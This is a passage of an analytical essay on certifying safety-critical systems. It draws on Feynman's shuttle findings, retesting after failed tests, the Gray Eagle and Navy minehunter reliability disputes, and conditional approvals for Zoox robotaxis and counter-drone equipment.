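Besides the O-rings, Feynman found a similar decline in the rules for the shuttle's main engines, where it is easier to follow because the rules had numbers in them. NASA seems to have started with a rule that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the time to be certified. Because mechanics kept replacing major parts, certifiers began to apply the rule to components instead of whole engines. Inspectors then found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375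 seconds at full power. The certifiers abandoned the factor of two and set the limit for those blades at that same 1,375 seconds. The crack might have started well before then, since the previous inspection was at 1,100 seconds.

Finally, NASA stopped counting a cracked blade as a failure and counted only a broken one. By that definition, no engine had ever failed.

Feynman admitted that the last change might have been harmless. If cracks always grow slowly, mechanics can find a cracked blade between flights and replace it. Engineers learn from experience, and some departures from a specification turn out not to matter. An organisation that grounded its vehicles over every anomaly would rarely fly, so it would be wrong to treat every accepted anomaly as a step towards disaster.

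But running a cracked engine without an accident isn't enough to show that the crack is harmless. At the time, the US Federal Aviation Administration counted any blade crack as a failure. It was considering giving engine makers credit for the time a crack takes to grow, but only after careful analysis, using known models, within a known range of experience and with thoroughly tested materials. According to Feynman, the shuttle engine met none of these conditions. NASA's evidence included three engines that had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, none of which had broken. This is some evidence of safety, but three engines can't rule out a fracture on one flight in ten, let alone one in 1,000.

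The shuttle's flight software shows that this decline wasn't inevitable, even within NASA. A separate group tested each new version as a customer would, looking for faults. When the group found an error, which had happened only about six times, the developers treated it as very serious and studied its cause to avoid similar mistakes. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, which they considered unnecessary so late in the shuttle's life. Feynman disagreed, because even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another. He thought NASA should save money by making fewer changes instead of testing each one less.

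### When repair is only another try

Companies can abuse the process of repair and retesting too. An unsafe system with a 10% chance of passing each attempt has about a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.9⁵). A company could therefore change only the version number, keep testing until the system passes, and submit the passing result.

The company should have to report every test attempt, because the regulator's confidence in a system that passes should depend on how many attempts it took. Suppose the regulator starts with even odds that the system is safe. If it sees a single pass, it should be 90% confident that the system is safe. If it knows only that the company had up to five attempts and passed at least once, it should be about 71% confident. If it sees that an unchanged system failed four times and then passed, it should be about 0.14% confident.

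A real repair makes the earlier failures less relevant, because they happened to a different system. The more likely the repair was to work, the less those failures matter. In the same example, a system that has failed once has a 10% chance of being safe. If the engineers then change nothing that matters, a pass on the second attempt only brings the chance back to 50%. If their repair had an even chance of fixing an unsafe system, and no chance of making a safe one unsafe, a pass brings it to about 92%. Before a retest, the company should therefore explain what caused the failure and why the change removes that cause, not just report that it retrained the network and the system seems better.

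Even a real change may fix the car's performance in the test without removing the danger on the road. If the engineers retrain the car's software on recordings of its three failures, the software may learn to recognise only this dummy, in this coat, between these parked vehicles. The car would then stop every time on the track but could still miss a woman in a dark coat on an ordinary street.

Passing the three cases that the engineers have just been working on is poor evidence that they have solved the general problem. A retest therefore needs fresh cases, with different figures, clothes, streets and light, and the developer shouldn't see them beforehand. Testers should also repeat the old cases to check that the change hasn't broken something that used to work.

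Fresh cases can be expensive. Once a developer has studied why its system failed a case, that case is no longer fresh, and testers have to find another. This is manageable in simulation, where a computer can generate thousands of variations, but much harder for an army that can afford only 30 realistic missions. If the army uses all 30 in the first test and the weapon fails, it has none left for the retest. Holding some back would be wiser, although it would weaken the first test.

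### The norm in military rules and vehicle law

American military rules and vehicle law include parts of this norm. The military safety standard ranks ways to deal with a hazard from most to least effective. Engineers should first try to eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material. If they can't, they should change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe, then consider a safety device, then a warning device. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last.

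The company with the dusk problem can't remove pedestrians from the streets, so it would look first at better sensors or lower speeds beside parked vehicles, and then at a separate emergency brake. An alarm for a remote supervisor would be less effective, and telling staff to be careful at dusk would be the weakest measure on the list, which doesn't include lowering the requirement. The U.S. Department of Defense advises programmes not to rely on instructions and training alone when an accident could kill or permanently disable somebody. It also requires them to check that every measure they choose is in place and works.

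The standard treats software differently from hardware because past data can't provide a reliable failure rate for new software. Programmes decide how much checking the software needs based on how bad an accident could be and how much control the software has. Software that acts autonomously and could kill someone needs the most checking, with analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. These provisions come from the 2012 text, but GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amended edition from September 2023 as current.

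Directive 3000.09 requires retesting after any change made to a weapon following its initial operational testing. A new or revised operating state needs its own tests, and some changes may require another operational test of the whole weapon. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal systems. If a change to the weapon's algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings takes it outside what they approved, they must review it again at both stages.

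Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, called this rule on modified weapons "particularly consequential". But Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, also pointed out that the new version softened another provision, which once required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected and now requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. The new wording is more realistic, since no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will always work, but it leaves more to judgement. An official who decides what counts as sufficient only after seeing the results is moving the threshold.

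The U.S. Department of Defense directive lets the Deputy Secretary waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't mention the separate section that requires testing. A programme with a waiver would therefore still have to test its weapon. However, it would lose an important check on the quality of that testing, because officials use the senior review to verify that the tests assessed the weapon under realistic conditions.

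Vehicle law contains a more direct duty to repair and applies it even to vehicles that people have already bought. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a manufacturer must notify the government and owners when it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety, or when it decides that a vehicle doesn't comply with a federal safety standard. The Secretary of Transportation can also order a recall after giving the manufacturer a chance to argue against it. A company that is slow to connect a defect with safety can therefore postpone the repair, at least until the Secretary acts.

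Once the duty applies, the U.S. Code lets the manufacturer choose whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price, less depreciation. If the manufacturer chooses repair but doesn't do it adequately within a reasonable time, normally 60 days after the owner brings the vehicle in, it must replace the vehicle or give a refund. Dealers may not deliver affected new vehicles to buyers until they are fixed.

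The manufacturer can apply for an exemption only on the ground that the problem is inconsequential to safety, and the Secretary must first publish a notice and let anyone comment. If the company's car failed to stop for people in dark clothing, the company would have to argue in public that this defect doesn't matter to safety. It couldn't avoid a recall by showing that better sensors would cost too much.

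## When a requirement may be changed after a failed test

The rule that a failed system needs repair depends on the requirement being right. Planners often write requirements years before anyone builds the system, when they can only guess how people will use it and how long repairs will take. If a guess is badly wrong, engineers may spend years trying to achieve performance that nobody needs. This is the best argument for changing a requirement after a failed test.

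The argument was at least partly right about the US Army's MQ-1C Gray Eagle drone, but much weaker for a robot vessel the Navy built to hunt for mines. Human operators control much of what both machines do, and the disputed requirements concerned breakdowns rather than wrongful attacks. But officials faced the same choice a regulator faces when a driverless car fails a stopping test.

### The Gray Eagle's reliability

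The Gray Eagle is a surveillance drone that can carry up to four Hellfire missiles. The Army introduced it in 2009 to meet urgent needs in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to AINonline's *More Gray Eagle UAVs Bought by U.S. Army; Improved Version Proposed* (2013). Its initial operational test ran from 30 July to 17 August 2012. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that the Army started the test even though the Pentagon officials who oversee developmental testing had recommended against it.

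The Army required the aircraft to average 100 hours between aborts, but it averaged 55. The ground control station was required to average 150 hours and averaged 44. Yet the system was available for combat 81% of the time, above the required 80%. DOT&E concluded that the modelling assumptions behind the reliability thresholds were invalid, and the Army began to reconsider the thresholds.

A system can miss its reliability threshold and still meet its availability goal because availability also depends on how long repairs take. In the simplest case,

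availability = hours between failures / (hours between failures + hours of repair)

Suppose planners expect each repair to take 25 hours. The aircraft then needs 100 hours between failures to be available 80% of the time. If repairs really take 12 hours, 48 hours between failures is enough, and the planners have asked for about twice the reliability their goal requires.

The Gray Eagle's margin was thin, though. In 2015 DOT&E put its availability in the same test at 76%, which would have missed an 80% goal, although that figure may be a different measure from combat availability.

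Besides being available, a drone needs to stay overhead when soldiers are under fire. If every abort by the aircraft or the ground station ended a mission, a drone that exactly met both thresholds would complete about 85% of ten-hour missions, and one that performed as the Gray Eagle did in the test would complete about 66%. Crews may be able to switch to spare equipment, so the real gap was probably smaller. But an official who wanted to lower the thresholds would need evidence other than an availability figure to show that the Army could tolerate the extra aborts.

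Army leaders had already decided that reliability could wait. According to an official's account reported by the defence writer Gourley, they had the chance at briefings to pause upgrades and work on reliability. They replied that the drones weren't missing missions in theatre and that "we'll fix the reliability later". Their decision may have been sensible in wartime, but it wasn't evidence that the reliability thresholds were too high.

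### How the minehunter's requirement fell

The Navy started the Remote Minehunting System in 1993. Its main component was an unmanned diesel vehicle that travelled mostly under water and towed a sonar, so a ship and its crew could stay out of the minefield. The Navy later decided to operate it from the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship that can carry different equipment for different missions.

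*Remote Minehunting System* (Bailey, Gallo and colleagues, 2010) lists the results of seven tests and reports that the system was originally required to run for an average of 150 hours between operational mission failures and be available 80% of the time. That requirement was twice as strict as the one the programme later claimed to have met.

| Test | Hours between mission failures | Availability |
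|---|---|---|
| April 2005 | 22 | 58% |
| August 2006 | 76 | 97% |
| September 2006 | 46 | 90% |
| February 2007 | 58 | 93% |
| June 2008 | 42 | 72% |
| July 2008 | 92 | 46% |
| September 2008 | 12 | 61% |

The system never came close to 150 hours. The Navy nevertheless bought three vehicles in July 2005, three months after the first of these tests, and five more by April 2008, for $103.7 million in all.

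In December 2009 the Navy told Congress that the cost per unit had risen by 85%, partly because it had halved its order. By law, a programme with an overrun that large is presumed cancelled unless the Secretary of Defense certifies it (Congressional Research Service, *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, 2011). By spring 2010, the Navy said the 150-hour threshold was outdated because it did not account for the Littoral Combat Ship. A newer assessment put the minimum at 75 hours.

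In May 2010 the Pentagon's office for root-cause analysis, PARCA (2010), observed that the system hadn't reached even the reduced requirement. On 1 June the Pentagon's acquisition chief certified the programme and ordered a repair effort with a target of 75 hours. This target applied only to the vehicle, whereas the 150 hours had applied to the whole system.

A different ship can be a good reason for a different threshold. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* for 2010 justified the change by citing models in which 75 hours between failures gave the required 80% availability. But the earlier tests give little support for a link between those two measures. The system exceeded 80% availability with only 46 hours between failures in September 2006, and was available just 46% of the time with 92 hours between failures in July 2008. By the simple formula above, each failure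 put the system out of action for about five hours in the earlier test and 108 in the later one. The Navy couldn't know whether 75 hours was enough until it knew how long repairs would take.

### How 31 hours became 192

By 2013 the vehicle appeared much more reliable. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2014) gives it 213.7 hours between failures, nearly three times the new requirement, over 855 hours of operation. The programme office therefore dropped the third phase of repairs as unnecessary. Another 18 missions late that year gave 192.5 hours. DOT&E assessed the same missions and got 31.3 hours for the vehicle, even though it counted only failures that the ship's crew couldn't fully repair.

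Each figure is the number of operating hours divided by the number of failures, so errors in the two counts multiply. The Navy's figure of 192.5 hours per failure came from 385 hours and two failures. If only half of those hours had been genuine and there had been six failures, the figure would have been about 32.

DOT&E found errors of both kinds. The Navy had counted the time that sailors spent analysing data after a mission, when the vehicle was out of the water and switched off. It had also missed several critical failures that would have stopped a real mission.

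According to DOT&E, the official measure for the repair programme included analysis time, allowed extra maintenance if technicians finished within two hours, and left out several kinds of critical failure. Technicians can often replace a part that quickly at a pier, but not easily in a minefield. The contractor also tested the vehicle from shore in calm conditions, so it avoided the strain of launch and recovery by a ship. DOT&E thought the measure alone had at least doubled the contractor's result.

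Counting time ashore as test time can make weak evidence of reliability look strong. Four failures in 855 hours would show, with 95% confidence, that the vehicle averaged at least 93 hours between failures. But DOT&E recorded only 438 hours in the water for what appears to be the same testing. At the same confidence level, four failures in 438 hours would support a minimum average of only 48 hours, well short of the requirement.

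More realistic tests followed, mostly aboard a Littoral Combat Ship. Between September 2014 and August 2015, the system ran for 568 hours and failed 31 times, or once every 18.3 hours. The vehicle accounted for 25 of those failures, or one every 22.7 hours. In 2010, DOT&E had estimated one vehicle failure every 21.8 hours, so there was no good evidence that years of repairs had made the vehicle more reliable. The Navy's own estimate had dropped to 39 hours, below the 44.4 hours it reported for the start of the repair programme.

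In August 2015 the test director, Michael Gilmore, urged the Pentagon's acquisition chief not to let the Navy's estimates reach Congress, according to a memo obtained by Defense News. The Navy agreed that the vehicles failed too often but said they could still accomplish their missions. Army leaders had made much the same argument for the Gray Eagle.

The minehunter's tests contradicted it. In the final months of testing, a ship with four vehicles averaged five hours of minehunting a week, less than a tenth of the planned pace. Six times, the crew couldn't get a vehicle back aboard and a support boat had to tow it to port.

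After two senators wrote to express concern, the Navy commissioned an independent review, and in early 2016 it cancelled the programme. DOT&E reported that the Navy had concluded that shore-based measures made the vehicle seem more mature than it was. A senior defence official quoted in Defense Daily's *Lockheed's Remote Minehunting System Cancelled* blamed the vehicle's poor reliability, not the sonar.

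A requirement of 75 hours between failures depends on rules for what counts as an hour and what counts as a failure. Loosening those rules relaxes the requirement, as lowering the number does, but is harder for outsiders to notice. NASA relaxed a requirement this way when it stopped counting cracked turbine blades as failures.

Sometimes the counting rule is too strict. It is unreasonable to count a radio fault as a mission failure if a sailor can clear it from the ship in a minute and the search continues. But testers should decide which faults count before the test, by asking whether each one would stop a real mission. If they change the rule later, they should recount the old results under the new rule, because otherwise the change will look like an improvement in the machine.

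### What a proper change requires

A new threshold should be recalculated from what users need, not from the system's score. For the Gray Eagle, analysts could measure how long repairs take, ask how many aborts soldiers can tolerate, and use the answers to calculate the threshold. Ideally, they wouldn't know how the drone had performed, because knowing that it managed 55 hours would make a threshold of 50 seem more reasonable.

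The reason for the change should also have been valid if the system had passed. A wrong assumption about repair times meets this condition, because it would have been just as wrong if the Gray Eagle had flown for 200 hours without an abort. The Navy's point about the Littoral Combat Ship might meet it too. The point could still be true even though it was convenient for the Navy to raise it when the programme faced cancellation.

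Reviewing requirements only after systems fail them can make standards too lax overall. Suppose planners mistakenly set ten thresholds too high and ten too low. Officials who review only the failed requirements will mostly find the thresholds that are too high. They could have a good reason for every reduction and still leave most of the low ones uncorrected. They should therefore also review the requirements that systems pass.

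Someone outside the programme should decide whether to change a requirement. With the Gray Eagle, the Army was reconsidering thresholds for a drone that it was already using and wanted to keep buying. DOT&E reported that in July 2012 an Air Force council lowered the reliability threshold for another armed drone, the MQ-9 Reaper, from 500 hours between critical failures. A council like this is separate from the programme office, but it belongs to the service that wants the aircraft.

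Testers shouldn't set the threshold either. In its 2005 report, DOT&E said that keeping operational test agencies out of setting requirements is a principle of objective testing. A tester who set the threshold would have a stake in defending it. Testers can still supply evidence, as DOT&E did when it found the Gray Eagle's modelling assumptions invalid.

Whoever makes the change should publish the old threshold, the new one, the reason and the system's result against both. Congress has applied a similar idea to costs. Programmes used to be able to avoid reporting an overrun by adopting a new baseline, so Congress required them to compare their costs with the original baseline as well. A safety regulator could require the same comparison, so that if a driverless car was approved under a limit of three failures in 1,000, the public record would still show that it had failed the original limit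 of one in 1,000.

Finally, the system has to pass a test against the new threshold, and independent testers have to count the failures. The Army's record on the Gray Eagle is mixed. It planned to test any new thresholds in a follow-on test, but postponed that test from August 2013 to April 2015, according to the Department of Defense's *MQ-1C Gray Eagle December 31, 2012 SAR* (2013). The Pentagon approved full-rate production in July 2013 without waiting for it. In the follow-on test, the drone was available 87.4% of the time, and DOT&E judged it suitable for operations.

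The U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) dates a new version of the drone's requirements document to 17 July 2015, five weeks after the follow-on test ended. If that version set new reliability thresholds, the Army approved them after seeing the results of the test meant to check them, and a later test would have been needed. DOT&E reported that by 2018 an extended-range version of the drone had met the Army's reliability requirements for the aircraft and ground equipment, but not for the radar. This is better evidence, but it concerns a modified aircraft, so it can't settle whether the original drone was reliable enough.

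These conditions might not have stopped the Navy from halving the minehunter's requirement. The Navy had a reason based on the ship, an official outside the Navy adopted the new figure, and reports to Congress included it. But the vehicle couldn't reach 75 hours either, and independent testers could show this because they counted the hours and failures themselves. Without that check, the Navy could have kept buying vehicles based on the 213.7-hour figure.

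### Requirements that no system can meet

Suppose no available sensor can detect people in dark clothing at dusk well enough for a car to stop 999 times in 1,000. The limits of current sensors are not evidence of how many missed stops are tolerable, though the company might argue that a requirement nobody can meet is pointless. If the regulator set the limit correctly, driverless cars aren't ready for those streets at dusk.

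A lower reliability threshold would be justified if the underlying need could be met another way. An army that can't build a drone that rarely breaks down, for example, might buy more drones and repair them faster. The Navy made a similar argument when it treated one of the two vehicles on each ship as a spare. But a plan to compensate for unreliable machines needs its own test. In the Navy's testing, the ship averaged only 3.5 days at sea before it lost all its minehunting capability, needed outside repair help or had to return to port.

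An official might also decide that an imperfect machine is better than the current alternative, such as sending sailors into a minefield. That could justify a waiver, but not a lower requirement.

It is better to find infeasible requirements before building the system. DOT&E has urged planners to settle early on requirements that are operationally relevant, technically feasible and testable. According to GAO, the congressional watchdog, the Army did something similar with its planned Ground Combat Vehicle. Before development began, an independent team raised concerns about the number of requirements and the seven-year schedule, and the Army cut the number of requirements by about 25%. Whether or not the cuts were wise, the Army could not have made them to excuse a failed test.

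### Requirements that are too low

The minehunter's requirements were also too lenient in some respects. In 2014 DOT&E warned that the system could meet every key threshold and still be unable to do its job. The search-rate requirement, for example, set no limit on false alarms and left out the time needed to plan a search, travel to the area, check suspicious objects and recover from breakdowns. A vehicle that searched quickly but mistook hundreds of rocks for mines could have met this requirement and still left the crew with weeks of extra work.

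The Navy and the Pentagon's Joint Requirements Oversight Council had approved these requirements only months earlier, so approval from outside the programme doesn't guarantee a sensible standard. A developer whose system has just passed also has little reason to point out that the test was too easy.

If records from the first year show that the driverless car fleet met 30,000 people in the road instead of the expected 10,000, the regulator would have to tighten the limit from one missed stop in 1,000 to one in 3,000 to keep the yearly total at ten missed stops. The company would then need three times as many trials to support its claim that the car meets the limit.

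The fact that the company built the car to the old limit and passed fairly isn't a reason to keep that limit, because the people stepping into the road are in just as much danger whether or not the company followed the rules. It might justify helping the company pay for the changes, or giving it some time if the extra risk is small.

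## Conditional fielding: limited use before testing is complete

Officials sometimes have to decide whether to use a system before anyone knows if it meets its requirements. Suppose the company has repaired the car that lost track of people in dark clothing, and the car has since stopped for the dummy in all 3,000 new trials. Those trials are good evidence about stopping on a track but poor evidence about how often the car will seriously injure somebody in city traffic, which only millions of miles on real roads can show.

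Conditional fielding means putting a system into real use before testing is complete, under limits on place, number, time or task. The regulator might let 100 of the repaired cars carry paying passengers in one city for a year while the company collects the missing evidence. This makes sense only if the evidence is hard to get any other way. If the car has completed only 1,500 of its 3,000 track trials, the company should finish the rest first, because a car that fails to stop on the track hits a dummy rather than a person.

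### How it differs from a waiver or a trial

Conditional fielding leaves the requirement unchanged, so it isn't a relaxation. It also differs from a waiver, where officials know that the system falls short and can estimate the harm in advance. Under conditional fielding nobody can estimate the harm well, so officials need a way to learn about it quickly and to stop using the system. A company whose car has failed a valid test needs to repair the car or get a waiver, because the defect is already known.

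Like conditional fielding, a field trial takes place in real surroundings, but its purpose is to collect information, and nobody depends on the system to do a job. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has done both with its pods, which have no steering wheel or pedals. In 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, let Zoox demonstrate the pods in listed areas and on listed routes. The rides were free, and Zoox wanted to learn from early riders' experience, according to NHTSA's letter to the company. In July 2026 NHTSA let Zoox start a commercial service under conditions. The pods stayed the same, but a paid service has customers who rely on it and brings in revenue that the company loses if the service stops.

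### The parts of a conditional approval

A conditional approval should state what evidence the system needs before it enters service, where it may operate and how many may be in use. It should also say who will monitor the system, what would trigger its withdrawal, when the approval expires and what testing the developer must still complete. Several of these conditions depend on each other, so a withdrawal trigger based on injuries, for example, works only if someone is recording them.

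The entry evidence doesn't have to show that the system is safe, but it should limit how dangerous the system could plausibly be. Suppose human drivers cause one serious injury per 5 million miles, or 0.2 per million, and the company has driven 3 million miles with safety drivers and no serious injuries. By the rule of three, the car's own rate could still be as high as 1 per million. If the regulator will tolerate at most two more injuries than human drivers would have caused, then

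permitted miles = 2 / (1 − 0.2) = 2.5 million

If the fleet drives those miles without a serious injury, the upper bound falls to about 0.55 per million, and the regulator can allow another 5.8 million miles by the same calculation. This bound is slightly too low, because the safety drivers probably prevented some injuries in the first 3 million miles. But without entry evidence, a regulator would have no upper bound and would have to guess at a cap.

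Engineers can also collect the entry evidence in stages. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) describes how a German research project prepared four vehicles for a public demonstration. People first drove the vehicles by hand at up to about 5 km/h, then without that limit. Automated driving with safety drivers came next, followed by a rehearsal without guests. Before each stage, engineers had to document the remaining risk, an outside certification agency made a recommendation, and a committee decided whether to proceed. In May 2023 three of the vehicles carried passengers, but only on a test track, so the project doesn't show how well the process would work in a city. The team also noted that Waymo didn't disclose its criteria for moving from the track to public roads or for removing safety drivers.

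A limited operating domain keeps the system out of untested conditions. It also makes the results easier to interpret. Five million miles driven in one city are useful evidence about that city, but if they were spread evenly across 50 cities, they would be weak evidence about any of them.

The number of cars needs a cap because they all run the same software. Unlike a careless human driver, a faulty update can endanger the people around every car in the fleet at once. Capping miles is better than capping vehicles, since a company can double the exposure by running each car for twice as long.

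Without monitoring, the regulator may not learn about injuries. Until 2021, NHTSA had no rule requiring companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. It heard about them from the news, police and local officials, or companies that chose to tell it, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). If a regulator in that position ordered a service to stop after four injuries, it might not find out that the limit had been reached.

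The regulator should set withdrawal triggers before the launch, for the same reason that testers should set a pass mark before a test. After the fourth injury, the company will have every reason to argue that one of them shouldn't count. Some behaviours should also end the service the first time they occur, whatever the injury count. If a recording of the first crash shows the car accelerating towards a person it has misclassified as a shadow, the regulator shouldn't wait for three more before ending the service.

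If permission for limited use expires on a fixed date, the company has to justify an extension. Without an expiry date, the regulator has to build a case for withdrawal, and by then the company has customers and employees who will oppose it.

An expiry date on the permission works badly without a duty to finish testing, because officials may renew the permission based on the old evidence. Promised tests do get delayed, as the Gray Eagle's follow-on test was. A developer has more reason to finish the tests if it can't sell more systems until it does.

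### When four injuries end the service

A withdrawal trigger is less protective than it sounds. Suppose a fleet of 100 taxis drives 5 million miles a year, or 50,000 miles each. Human drivers would seriously injure one person on average over that distance, and the regulator will stop the service at the fourth serious injury.

If the injuries are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. When the expected number is m, the chance of exactly k injuries is

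e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

A fleet that matches human drivers has m = 1 and about a 2% chance of reaching four injuries in a year. A fleet that injures people 2.5 times as often has m = 2.5 and only about a 24% chance. So the dangerous fleet finishes the year without triggering the rule roughly three times in four.

The regulator could choose a stricter trigger, but that would stop more safe fleets too.

| Service stops at | Chance of stopping a fleet that matches human drivers | Chance of stopping a fleet 2.5 times as dangerous |
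|---|---|---|
| 1 serious injury | 63% | 92% |
| 2 | 26% | 71% |
| 3 | 8% | 46% |
| 4 | 2% | 24% |

The best trigger depends partly on what happens when the company has to stop. If it loses its permit for good, a 26% chance of losing it through bad luck is very high. If it only has to park its cars for two weeks while investigators look at the recordings, stopping at two injuries seems reasonable.

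If the regulator hears about only 60% of serious injuries, the chance that a four-injury limit stops the dangerous fleet falls from 24% to about 7%. Annual renewals can also hide a problem if they reset the injury count to zero. The dangerous fleet would then have about a 43% chance of still being in service after three years.

A larger fleet would give a clearer answer but could cause more harm before it was stopped. If the fleet were ten times as large, human drivers would be expected to cause ten serious injuries a year over the same distance. If the regulator stopped the service at 18 injuries, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have about a 1% chance of being stopped within a year, and the dangerous fleet would have about a 94% chance. But the dangerous fleet would typically reach 18 injuries after eight or nine months, about 11 more than human drivers would have caused over the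 same distance. The small fleet would cause at most 1.5 extra injuries a year on average.

Counting minor collisions partly solves this problem. Suppose a fleet of 100 cars that matches human drivers averages 20 minor collisions a year, and the dangerous one averages 50. A rule that stops a fleet when it reaches 30 in a year would stop the safe fleet about 2% of the time and the dangerous one almost every time. As with using crashes to predict deaths, this works only if minor collisions rise in step with serious injuries.

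### The Zoox exemption

Zoox needed an exemption because its pod does not meet federal rules written for cars with drivers. US law lets NHTSA exempt vehicles from its safety standards on four grounds. A small manufacturer can apply on the ground of economic hardship and, if approved, build exempt vehicles for up to three years. Any manufacturer can apply if it is developing a new safety feature or a low-emission vehicle, or if its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. According to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, exemptions on these three grounds cover up to 2,500 vehicles a year for up to two years.

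NHTSA exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards on the ground that its robotaxi is as safe overall as a vehicle that meets them. The waived requirements include some for wipers, mirrors and manual brake controls, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas*, and the exemption runs until 31 July 2028. Legally this is a waiver, since the standards remain in force, but they cover equipment, and NHTSA has not yet written one for driving software. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the robotaxi's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements but that the agency still wanted to make sure the software would drive properly, as reported in The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*.

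NHTSA therefore used an exemption for wipers and mirrors to attach conditions to the software. Zoox's pods may not drive in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight, and remote assistants must be available at all times, according to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson. Zoox must disclose major software releases, report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and supply data and video after incidents. NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion, and can order every pod to stop if it finds an imminent safety risk.

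These conditions include most parts of a good conditional approval, but the cap on fleet size is loose. In July 2026 Zoox had 105 pods, which at 50,000 miles each per year would together drive about as far as the small fleet in the example. The exemption allows 5,000 over two years. At the same mileage, 5,000 pods would drive 250 million miles a year. That would mean 50 serious injuries a year at the example's human rate, or 125 at 2.5 times that rate.

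NHTSA relies more on what it calls operational authorizations, which set out where and how the pods may run, and which the company can ask to change as its software improves. NHTSA argues that fixed terms are impractical for a system that may start at low speed in a small area and later acquire entirely different capabilities. This is reasonable, and the mileage formula above is similar, since a fleet that drives without injuries earns more miles. But a company will mostly ask for expansion, so somebody at the agency has to look for reasons to refuse. The public also has less say over these changes. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) invited comments on Zoox's application and on the conditions it might impose. It plans to publish later authorizations only after it has decided to issue them.

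The two-year limit is weaker than it looks because it applies to production. A pod built in July 2028 stays subject to the exemption's terms for the rest of its life, so it could carry passengers for years after the exemption ends. A manufacturer that submits a proper renewal application at least 60 days before the exemption expires also keeps it until NHTSA decides. These rules are reasonable for a car without sun visors, but they do little to protect people from bad driving software. NHTSA can end an exemption that no longer serves the public interest, but the agency, rather than the manufacturer, must then justify the decision.

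Zoox was also changing its software just before the approval. In July it recalled all 105 pods for an update because they might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at the scene of an emergency. Zoox was right to fix the fault, but as a result it had little driving experience with the latest version when NHTSA cleared the paid service.

A company that installs similar software in an ordinary car, with a steering wheel and pedals, doesn't need an exemption and so avoids these conditions. NHTSA is also rewriting the equipment standards and expects that individual exemptions may then become unnecessary. A rule requiring mirrors in a car with no driver is mistaken, so changing it is proper. But if the exemptions end before the agency finishes its planned standards for driving performance, the conditions on new pods' software could disappear too.

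States add their own permit requirements. Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* reports that Zoox planned to start charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, but needs permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission before it can do so in California. Separate permits let one authority stop a service even if another is satisfied. California's Department of Motor Vehicles used this power in October 2023 to suspend the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless testing permit.

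### Interim approvals for counter-drone equipment

The Pentagon has adopted a looser form of conditional fielding for equipment that detects and stops drones. Some of this equipment is not autonomous, but the approval rules apply to all of it. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum telling officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. Operators can then use the equipment while others complete the longer-term documentation, according to ExecutiveGov.

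Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that officials must also treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who refuses a request has to send a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an official hasn't acted after 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office. According to the department's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the memorandum doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise the safety of the public or service members.

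Recording delay makes sense because an official who approves a faulty jammer can expect an investigation, while one who takes six months to approve a good jammer may never hear about the drone it would have stopped. But the memorandum may push officials too far towards approval. They have to justify a refusal in writing, and the press release mentions no similar duty for an approval, so an official who is unsure will find it easier to approve.

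Much also depends on what "manageable" means. Loba and colleagues warn that people can agree a vehicle must be "safe" while having different ideas of safety, and the same could easily happen here. A base commander might call a risk manageable if the jammer rarely fails, while an airline might care only whether it disrupts navigation. The press release also mentions no cap on numbers, monitoring plan or withdrawal trigger, so these depend on whoever writes each approval. An approval need not have an expiry date, because it can be interim or conditional instead of time-limited.

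The memorandum also stops the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. This should save much duplicated work, but officials may apply old results to new surroundings. A jammer that caused no harm in an empty desert may interfere with airliners at a base beside an airport, so reviewers should treat the new location as a material change.

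Vincent (2026) explains in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* that jamming can disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners. In November the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice signed an agreement on this problem. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will assess proposed equipment quickly and recommend ways to reduce the risk. If it thinks more protection is necessary, it can take its own measures, including closing airspace. Closing airspace protects passengers by moving the aircraft, even when changing the jammer might be better.

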